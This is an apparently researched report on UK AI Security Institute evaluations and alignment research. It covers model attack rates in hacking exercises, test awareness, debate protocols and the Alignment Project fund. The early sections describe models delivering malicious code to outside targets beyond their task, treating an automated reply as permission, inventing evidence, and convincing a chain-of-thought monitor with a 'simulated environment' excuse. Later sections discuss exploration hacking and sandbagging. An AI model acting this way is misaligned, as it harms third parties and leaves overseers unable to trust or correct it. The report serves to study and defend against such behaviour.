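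| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The attack in July was evidently no fluke, but the percentages don't predict how often a model would attack someone in an ordinary hacking test, because the researchers had asked for scenarios likely to bring out this behaviour. The percentages are more useful for comparing models, and even then only when read alongside the reasons.

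GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, for example, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. In the replays of the July run, where Mythos 5 had already done the preparation, GPT-5.5 often continued the attack. Its zero therefore looks more like evidence of inability, and a more capable model with the same inclinations would score worse. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it reached its text limit before the exercise ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

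### Are the newer Claude models better behaved?

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in these exercises, but they also recognised them as alignment tests much more often, both during runs and when researchers asked afterwards. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs and identified a test 45% of the time when asked. A model that suspects an alignment test generally doesn't attack, so the improvement could come from better values, better detection of tests, or both.

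XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents Anthropic and the institute as disagreeing about what explains the drop. The institute's position is more cautious. It says it can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, but it doesn't claim that awareness explains all of it.

Anthropic has some evidence for its side. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model reasoned with less bias on a test that was not part of the training. But the newer models did worse in Anthropic's own simulations than in the institute's. In Anthropic's re-creation of the software-library incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In the institute's exercises, the rates for the latter two were 1% and 0.3%. The temptations in the two simulations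 were rather similar, but the rates differ at least thirtyfold, so neither can be taken as the models' rate in real use. All the harmful cases in Anthropic's version came after the models had correctly said that their environment was simulated.

### Three figures for GPT-6 Astra

Three sources give different figures for the UK institute's results on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card reports attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, the figure press reports tend to quote. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of attempts to deliver malicious code at 29%, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. The October investigation gives a figure of 32%.

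The 12% comes from an earlier version of the test. The institute found that Astra was noticing flaws in that simulation, so it made the simulated environment more convincing. For example, it gave the AI model that plays the outside world tools for details the model had been getting wrong, and more chances to fix its mistakes. The 29% and the 32% both come from the improved version. The October investigation ran each scenario three times for Astra and the September one five times, and the difference of three percentage points is about what chance would produce.

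Simulation awareness, a model's belief that its surroundings or tool results are simulated, still makes Astra's 32% figure hard to interpret. In 89% of the October runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. It sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking. An agent that correctly concludes that its attack would affect no one may be more willing to attack than it would be in reality, in which case 32% is too high. The newer Claude models' rates may instead be too low, if the models recognised that their own good behaviour was being tested.

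Souly and colleagues still think the behaviour is worrying. Within a single run, Astra often described a target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target that it had called probably real. It also invented evidence, in one case declaring a 64-character string fake because it supposedly had 63 characters. And an attack on an outside project broke the limits of the task whether or not the project existed. That last argument shows that Astra failed to follow instructions, but not that it would harm a real person.

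Astra's attack rate rose from 12% to 29% in the more realistic version of the simulation. If Astra had attacked mainly because it recognized the simulation, more realism should have led to fewer attacks. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the versions may differ in more than realism.

Clear instructions made a large difference, as they had in the system card's version. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early tests, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it tried in 4 of 49.

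Astra also asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios, which the older OpenAI models never did. Since the test simulated an agent working alone, the only reply was a standard automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. The requests are a good sign, because an operator who was present could have said no. But many companies run agents with nobody there to answer, and tests of autonomous agents commonly use an automated message like the institute's.

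OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but the institute found that Astra attacked outsiders almost five times as often. Both findings can be right, because a model can be more careful than its predecessor in ordinary work and still go further when it is stuck, particularly if it has become a much better hacker. OpenAI relied on evidence such as its honeypot test and replayed coding tasks from its own staff. The institute tested agents in exercises where every permitted approach had already failed and the internet seemed to have been left open by accident, and it switched off the filters that OpenAI expects to stop such attacks.

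### When a model's excuse convinces its monitor

Testers should be slow to excuse misbehaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation, because models also say this in real settings. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was simulated. OpenAI has found models reasoning that they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has said that nothing around it is real.

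Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents, including the malicious package. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to accept the same excuse, that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught the behaviour reliably.

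## What did the UK institute's own alignment theorists work on?

The Alignment Team, which was new in the spring of 2025, wanted a method of training AI systems that would give people reasons to trust them, even when the systems' work is too difficult for people to check. The team tested no particular model, whereas the institute's hacking exercises and sabotage simulations test models that companies have already trained.

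### Turning a proposal into a list of gaps

The team sketched the safety case a developer would need if a proposed alignment method worked, and treated each gap in it as a research problem. Pfau (2025) presented this in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* as a way for many people to work on alignment in parallel. UK AISI argued in the team's agenda that researchers without such a sketch tend to choose elegant problems or ones that are easy to experiment on, and neglect others that matter more.

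Each gap went to a field with the right tools:

- Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, could design training rules under which a liar can't win by making the other side's job too hard.
- Learning theorists could work out when training really arrives at the behaviour that the rules reward.
- Cognitive scientists could find out where human judges make the same mistake every time, and how to question them better.
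- Machine-learning researchers could build models with known faults and test remedies on them.

The team was betting that specialists could solve such problems without first becoming AI safety experts. It thought there were enough existing alignment problems for ten times as many theorists to work on. The institute later paid outside researchers to work on some of these problems.

The team targeted honesty first, partly because people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, and could let it do alignment research with less fear of sabotage. Honesty also seemed easier to define than other parts of alignment. The team's main sketch defines it as giving correct answers, even though an honest system can be mistaken. The agenda lists finding a better definition as an open problem.

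### How debate is supposed to work

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This stops working when the answers are too hard for people to judge, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed addressing it with a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner.

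*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a software change too large for anyone to review. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes a single step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change.

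The honest debater should win because a false conclusion must rest on at least one false step. An honest opponent can steer the debate to that step, then to the false part of it, until the judge can see the mistake. If every claim rests on ten subclaims and the argument is six levels deep, the full argument has a million endpoints, but the judge examines only one because a debate follows a single path. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though the players explored only one of the possible games.

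The 2018 proposal included a proof that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The researchers also tested a toy version of debate, described in Quanta Magazine. Two models saw an image of the number 5, and one argued that it was a 6. They took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model, which guessed the number correctly 89% of the time after six rounds, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels.

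The proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, tried it with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, from early 2020, describes a set-up in which two experts debated short, tricky physics questions, one of them defending a clearly worse answer. A judge had up to ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The aim was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

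Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then found one she couldn't fix. Irving recalled in a March 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, that dishonest debaters won by trying to "veer the debate into an area where everything is confusing". They built long arguments that sounded right, in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say there was a flaw somewhere, but the liar could answer that an opponent who really knew of a flaw would be able to point to it. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

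Refuting a false argument can take far more work than making it. Suppose a debate is about whether a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors, and for a large enough number nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. The liar says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but not which. The liar then divides whichever range the honest debater disputes into ten more. Making this argument takes almost no computation, but refuting it requires factoring the number. If one endpoint in a million contains the flaw, an honest debater who guesses will find it about once in a million debates, and training will reward the liar in the others.

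In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a way round this problem that requires debaters to write out the full argument. That stops a liar from hiding a flaw, but in the software example the code's author would have to explain why every piece of it works, which gives up most of the savings that made debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

The institute's sketch relies on a protocol with two sides. A prover makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims, while an estimator only has to give sensible probabilities, not find the flaw.

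1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover bets that the estimator's earlier probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right. It gains points if the new probabilities for the subclaims imply an error in the direction it named.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it.
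5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a lying prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can answer that one of the ten is false and each is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with its view that the main claim is false. The prover must now choose a subclaim and bet that the estimate is too low or too high. If it bets that 90% is too low and a judge checks the subclaim, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages to zero. The estimator therefore no longer loses because it can't locate the flaw.

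An honest prover can still win if the estimator gives a low probability to a true claim. The estimator must then either keep giving wrong probabilities until a human contradicts them, or give inconsistent ones and lose points. The points at stake grow with each round, so catching the estimator in a later round makes up for the prover's earlier losses.

However, the honest prover needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any one subclaim. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the argument is "ρ-stable" when the probability that its conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so an estimator could deny a true conclusion while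 being off by only one percentage point on each step. The prover would gain very little by exposing any of those errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover comes out ahead against any estimator if it has a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer. They also prove that for any lying prover, with or without a stable argument, some estimator can hold the prover's average winnings close to zero with comparable computing effort. It follows that if training reaches the best play for both sides, and the prover almost always has a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. Stability also makes training more practical. With ten subclaims and six levels, an honest opponent who guesses would need about a million debates to catch one flaw, whereas with ρ = 4 the useful signal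 takes on the order of 4,000 debates to appear.

"Comparable" overstates the result, though, because the bound on the estimator's extra computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the result is practical only if each step has few subclaims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a way to train one, because its construction needs the true answers at every step.

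Irving said in March 2026 that the 2025 paper had a flaw and that the problem was unsolved. The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability. After leaving the institute, Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." His statement is compatible with the corrected theorem, because nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes made a similar point in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the work by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She praised the technical achievement but saw little reason to worry less about obfuscated arguments, since the protocol avoids being fooled by them by rejecting honest arguments that look similar. One suggested remedy is to have AI systems prove mathematical claims in a form that software can check, and to keep debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces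 of evidence.

### The four claims a developer would have to defend

Buhl and colleagues apply debate to the threat that the institute's sabotage tests address. They imagine an AI research agent working in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one to two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. A copy of the model trained to check papers has to approve the paper in several separate debates before anyone uses it.

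| Claim | Evidence the developer could offer | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that efficient good players exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | Models may avoid strategies that training would reward, and ordinary training may never reach the best play |
| Playing the game well means giving correct answers, apart from a small fraction of errors | A proof that debate matches the result of exploring the full argument, and trials of human judges | Stability, human bias, and terms that change meaning between subclaims |
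| The error rate stays low when the system is in use | Continued training, with debates about the system's real work | Doesn't work where a single error can be disastrous |
| Errors at that rate can't add up to unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Misleading work that contains no false statement, and coordination between separate runs |

The sketch concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The sketch is useful for its last column, which supplied much of the team's research agenda.

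*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have written theirs after building a system, to justify deploying it. The criticism fits the institute's hacking template better than the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the system and where to run it before anyone has built it. But the sketch covers only one kind of harm in detail, and an engineer would want the others covered too.

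### Why 99.9% may not be enough

The second claim depends on what the team calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a training process will produce a system with a stated property if it gets enough resources, such as training time, good human judgements and a large enough network. A developer then needs separate evidence that its own training run came close to meeting those conditions. The team chose this approach because tests on current models may reveal too little about future ones, and fully verifying a powerful model mathematically may be unrealistic.

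Such guarantees usually specify a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.001, a system that gives a million answers will get about 1,000 wrong. Suppose 100 of the million answers are critical, for example because they are used to judge whether a new model is safe to release. If the errors fall at random, the chance that any of the 100 is wrong is about 10%. If the system can control where its errors fall, it can get all 100 wrong and still make only 1,000 errors in total. Standard learning theory treats errors as random, so it doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

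Buhl and colleagues respond by limiting the guarantee to "low-stakes" settings, where serious harm takes many bad actions, and by assuming that every error is as harmful as possible. Suppose an agent averages about 10 bad actions in a run of 10,000, and convincingly faking a research result takes 30. If errors were independent, fewer than one run in a million would contain that many. But a model that chose when to make its errors could make them all in one run. Resetting the data centre makes this harder to plan, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a model might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might settle on the same plan without communicating.

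Many of the most dangerous uses of AI aren't low-stakes. The team hoped to extend the argument to these uses, for instance by having debaters check several possible actions before the system takes one, but was far from confident that this would work.

### Exploration hacking and bad contexts

Training can only reinforce behaviour that a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain behaviour so that training won't reinforce it. In a debate, for example, a model might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Its results would level off, and its developers might conclude that training was complete. Exploration hacking is closely related to sandbagging, but it corrupts training as well as measurement.

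Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule out that the prover is holding back. One idea is to keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the prover wasn't holding back, assuming the estimator wasn't either. Another idea is to take many attempts from a trusted model, pick the best, and use it to estimate how much better the suspect model should be able to do. They also expect researchers to need new ways of looking inside models.

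A practical advantage of this problem is that showing a model has passed up no large rewards doesn't require defining scheming, which is notoriously difficult. In the discussion below the agenda, Irving wrote that the work had made him think exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than he had believed. He found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

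A related problem is finding "bad contexts", inputs that make an otherwise well-behaved model behave badly. The hidden passwords in the institute's auditing game changed a model's behaviour in much the same way. Testers who could find such inputs reliably could check whether a model was holding back in training and build training situations that resemble real use. For research on model internals, finding these inputs is a narrower goal than explaining a whole network. Learning theorists might instead ask what change in the training data would produce the bad behaviour.

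### Judges who are wrong in the same way

Random mistakes by human judges should cancel out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit a bias that judges share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which 297 people judged debates designed to exploit particular biases. Judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to pick the side the bias favoured, so a developer can't solve the problem simply by trusting its most confident judges. Experience of debating or judging debates didn't reliably help.

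Irving suggested changing the protocol instead. He assumed that people are wrong about some unknown 2% of the questions a debate might put to them. The protocol should then report uncertainty if changing the answers to some 2% of the questions could reverse the outcome. Researchers wouldn't need to know in advance which questions people are biased on, but they would still have to justify the 2%. The AI Security Institute included a version of this problem in its list for complexity theorists, asking whether the estimator could block questions that exploit human bias.

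A misaligned model could cause harm through its choice among correct answers. For example, a request for code usually has a huge number of valid solutions, and the model could choose one that is easier to attack later. The team wanted an "unexploitable search" method that would make such choices suitably random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a similar concern about debate, since a debater can stay honest and within its task but disclose information it shouldn't.

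### What the experiments have found

Experiments on debate have produced mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges, but AI judges weaker than the debaters mostly saw no comparable benefit. In one version of the test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. The rise was barely statistically significant, and the fall narrowly missed significance. AI judges matter because developers can't afford to have a human judge every training example.

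*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation. On coding and logic tasks, debate helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Developers can therefore use the shorter version, but the theory behind debate depends on long exchanges that narrow down to one checkable point. Irving says current models' accuracy falls after a couple of turns, while human experts can argue for hours.

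In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first training test of the prover-estimator protocol. They had small language models debate reading-comprehension questions, with larger models as the final judge. Neither side learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's reward was mostly negative, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

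Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between what the rules reward and what training can find, but the limitations they list suggest a simpler cause. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, very few for 2026, and the debates were too shallow for obfuscated arguments to arise. The researchers also trained the estimator to match the judge's answers, whereas in the original protocol it competes with the prover for points. The experiment shows that the protocol doesn't work easily with weak models, but it provides little evidence about strong ones.

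Successful debate experiments can also be misleading. In one study led by Akbir Khan, debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't read, and software verified their quotations from it. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that honest debaters kept winning when the researchers switched off the verification, although nothing in the rules then favoured the truth. The models were probably poor at inventing plausible lies, or somewhat inclined to be honest. A stronger and less honest model might have won while arguing for a false answer. Irving has also argued that most later experiments were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

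The team had planned better tests. In "sandwiching", a less expert person works with a model on a task, and researchers compare the result with an expert's. In another design, a red team trains a misaligned model, others apply an alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

### If debate does not work

Irving argues that theory is needed because experiments on current models cannot show how models that are much more capable will respond to training. He points to Go programs that train against an opponent of fixed strength. They learn tricks that beat that opponent, then lose badly to a better one. Similarly, a model that becomes more capable than its judges might learn to fool them instead of being right. Theorists can at least describe that situation mathematically and ask whether a method would fail in it. Irving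 says no one can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that any scalable oversight method works for such systems.

A commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate "to pan out", but was glad it had led the team to subproblems that would be useful anyway. Irving agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate. This is a good defence of part of the programme, because any method that relies on rewards has to deal with exploration hacking, and any method that relies on human judgement has to deal with shared human mistakes. The search for bad contexts would also help the institute's own testers, who can't try every situation in which a model might misbehave. The defence is weaker for work on relaxing the stability condition, which matters mainly if developers use something like prover-estimator debate.

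## Should a government do alignment research itself or pay others to do it?

The UK institute has tried both. Its Alignment Team developed the theory of debate in-house, and from July 2025 it also ran the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers. By summer 2026, several members of the team had left to start a nonprofit. Ministers had announced a second round of grants, but it no longer looked likely to happen that year.

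### The Alignment Project

The government launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15m. It offered grants, computing power from Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for companies with commercial ideas, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. The sum, about $20m, was large for this field, though grantees would spend it over more than one year. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of such work and Transformer's own main backer, had put about $12m into technical alignment and oversight the year before.

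The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* invites work on control as well as alignment, so an Alignment Project grant may also pay for research on monitoring.

By February 2026 more backers had joined, the total had reached £27m, and the institute had picked 60 projects in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1m. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, grantees can also get cloud computing on a scale that universities rarely have, and an institute researcher to discuss their work with.

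| Kind of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Government bodies and research funders | The UK institute, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
| AI and cloud companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS |
| Philanthropic and venture funders | Renaissance Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Sympatico Ventures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund |

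People quote the fund's size as £15m, £27m or £30m, and the figures are compatible. The fund started with £15m, and new partners added £12m in February 2026. The £30m figure comes from the former staff who ran the fund and is probably the later total rounded up, since the institute writes "over £27 million". None of these figures is the amount of British public spending. The February announcements give an amount for only one contribution, OpenAI's £5.6m, about a fifth of the total.

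### Choosing 60 projects from 800 applications

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Researchers at the institute, called research sponsors, judged whether the work was relevant, feasible, new and useful in practice, and whether the team was capable of doing it, according to the institute's *How to apply*. They rejected proposals that failed any one of these five criteria.

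The 101 applicants who got through then spent a few weeks improving their plans and budgets with a sponsor's help. A separate panel assessed the finished proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. Sponsors could not sit on the panel, because the institute expected them to favour proposals they had helped to write.

About one applicant in eight passed the first stage, and about six in ten of those received funding. The institute's own researchers therefore did most of the selecting. They rejected some 700 proposals before the independent panel saw any, and those applicants received no individual feedback.

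The Alignment Project's grant terms suit universities better than newcomers. The AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, against milestones. Lead applicants need an employment contract with the organisation that hosts the grant, which excludes most PhD students. An independent researcher may be paired with a host. If a grantee changes university, the agreement ends. Grantees own what they invent but must give the project a free licence to use it, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

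### What three of the projects are trying to do

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part of it tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can distinguish fact from opinion and is less likely to pick up bad habits from human writing. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language that people can read. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should judge claims without pursuing aims of its own. This resembles the institute's prover-estimator debate, except that both sides of a debate try to win.

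The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with their colleagues, are using mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time and what trade-offs that creates. They are also studying "memory design", which relies on the fact that an AI system, unlike a person, can be made to forget.

Suppose a firm wants to value a rival before making an offer. The rival could let an AI agent read its confidential accounts on condition that the agent reports only a price and then loses its memory of the rest. A human adviser could not credibly promise to do the same. The data-centre reset in the Alignment Team's debate-based safety case is a cruder version of this idea.

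At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If that holds for large models, developers could estimate how likely training is to end in a misaligned solution and perhaps change that probability. The project will test the method at a meaningful scale and check whether changing one component of the models makes it faster. Predictability would also help the institute's theorists, whose guarantees depend on training reaching the behaviour it rewards.

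Two other grants involve Stanford's management science department. In one, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. In the other, John Duchi's team will study what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

All of these describe plans, and the fund can't yet be judged on its results. The institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so those that started in early 2026 will finish by early 2028. Each must end with an evaluation report, which the fund's team checks against the agreed outcomes.

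### The second round

When the government announced the 60 grants, it said that a second round would open that summer (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The fund's website repeated this for a while. A later notice there states that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant programmes.

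The institute gave no reason in the notice. The most likely reason is staffing, since the people who ran the fund were leaving around the time the second round was due to open. The institute also got a new director in August, and the government scrapped the department that had housed it. Either change might have delayed a grant round without anyone deciding against it.

The gap matters because the UK institute's other grant programmes are mostly about different problems.

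| Programme | Size | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m in total, £50,000 to £1m per project | Alignment and control |
| Challenge Fund (the institute) | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Cyber-attacks, misuse, safeguards and other security problems |
| Systemic Safety Grants (the institute) | 20 projects | Risks from AI in finance, health care, energy and other systems that society depends on |
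| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59m in total | Provably safe AI |

According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, which describes the two smaller schemes, applicants to the Challenge Fund should propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project might meet this demanding test better than it first seems. Bergemann and Morris would be doing economics without the institute, but a grant can lead established theorists to work on a problem they might otherwise have left alone.

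Safeguarded AI, funded by ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious long-shot research, is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. Its goal of provable safety is closer to the institute's theoretical work than anything else on the list. ARIA also helps fund the Alignment Project, so the two British programmes overlap in purpose and partly in their source of money.

### Why the theorists left

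In May 2026 Irving, the chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and called the institute his favourite job to date. He would remain an adviser and start a nonprofit for alignment research.

He had also changed his mind about where such research can happen. When he left Google DeepMind for the institute, he thought most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, with its access to the best models and enormous computing power. He now calls that "a bad take". Some research does need those resources, but people inside a company easily come to believe that this research matters most. He thinks company safety teams have crowded into a fairly narrow set of strategies that may not be enough.

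By mid-June the nonprofit was named Sequent. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the Alignment Team had joined forces with Timaeus, a small organisation that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. The founders included Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the Alignment Team, and more of the team's researchers were due to join. Sequent has since renamed itself Resolution.

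In its launch announcement, Sequent argued that alignment theory needed a big organisation. It hoped to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and gave several reasons for wanting so many in one place:

- Progress in one field can fill a gap in another. A debate method is useless if the safe outcome exists on paper but training can't reach it, and learning theorists could say whether it can. Teams in separate organisations that swap ideas every six months would manage about six exchanges in three years.
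- AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with anyone who lacks good security, and a larger organisation can spread that cost over more projects.
- Sequent wants AI systems to do much of the research, which takes a great deal of computing. Theory should help here, because a proof gives the researchers another way, besides experiments, to catch work that only looks like progress.

The founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because "we might need to yell". They expect that if they find only obstacles, it will be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also worried about being drawn into the same few approaches as everyone else.

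The case Sequent's founders make is mainly about size, and is not a complaint about government. The difference in size turned out to be very large. Irving writes that friction with the civil service had decreased in many ways, and he spends much of his farewell urging people to apply for his job. A government institute already has some of what Sequent was looking for, including distance from the companies and reason to take security seriously.

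The nonprofit Resolution reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, had agreed to give it $108m, plus $52m if hiring goes well and its computing needs grow. The full $160m is about £120m at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant in February, while the institute has £66m a year for everything it does. Resolution's announcement gives no period for the grant, so the two sums aren't directly comparable. By August, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

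### What the institute kept

The AI Security Institute kept working on alignment after the staff departures. In the spring of 2026, its Red Team advertised for people to study misalignment, at salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, in a listing titled *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The Model Transparency team was recruiting until 7 June, according to the listing *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The institute continued to publish alignment tests in the autumn. In October, its job board still listed an Alignment group and the Red Team under "Solutions".

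In October, the AI Security Institute's only vacancy under Alignment was for someone to lead work on "Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations". The advert describes a new team, with Benjamin Hilton as hiring manager and Irving as an adviser. The team will work out how AI agents could cause harm, and then find countermeasures that the government is well placed to implement. It will draw on the national security community, whose expertise, according to the advert, is available only within government.

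None of the eight job titles on the job board pointed to theoretical work. The institute seems to have kept its testing work and lost much of its mathematical work, although vacancies are better evidence of what an employer wants than of what its current staff do. The new team's work would also be hard for an outside body to do. Focusing on such work looks like a sensible response to losing theorists to an organisation with more money for theory.

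### What a state gets from its own researchers

Researchers on the government's payroll can advise ministers at short notice. Irving recalls that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to help get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. He says he often saw technical reasoning inform important policy choices, mostly out of public view. A professor with a grant would be unlikely to get such a request, or to see the draft in time.

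Being useful in this way takes a lot of time away from research. When Irving started, he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases and 20% on broader questions. By the end he was spending 20% on alignment and 80% on the rest, across most of the institute's teams. The government may still have benefited from having such a well-informed adviser, but this is a stronger argument for employing people who could do alignment research than for having them do it.

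Officials can get some of the judgement that comes from doing alignment research by reading other people's papers, but not all of it. A developer may one day tell a minister that its models are safe because it trained them with debate, and the weaknesses of that claim are subtle. It took people who had run debates themselves to discover one of them, the problem of obfuscated arguments. Someone in government has to be able to ask the developer about that problem.

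A government also loses in-house judgement when the staff who have it leave. Irving's continuing role as an adviser reduces this loss, but he also runs a nonprofit in California, which takes up some of his time and may want things from the government.

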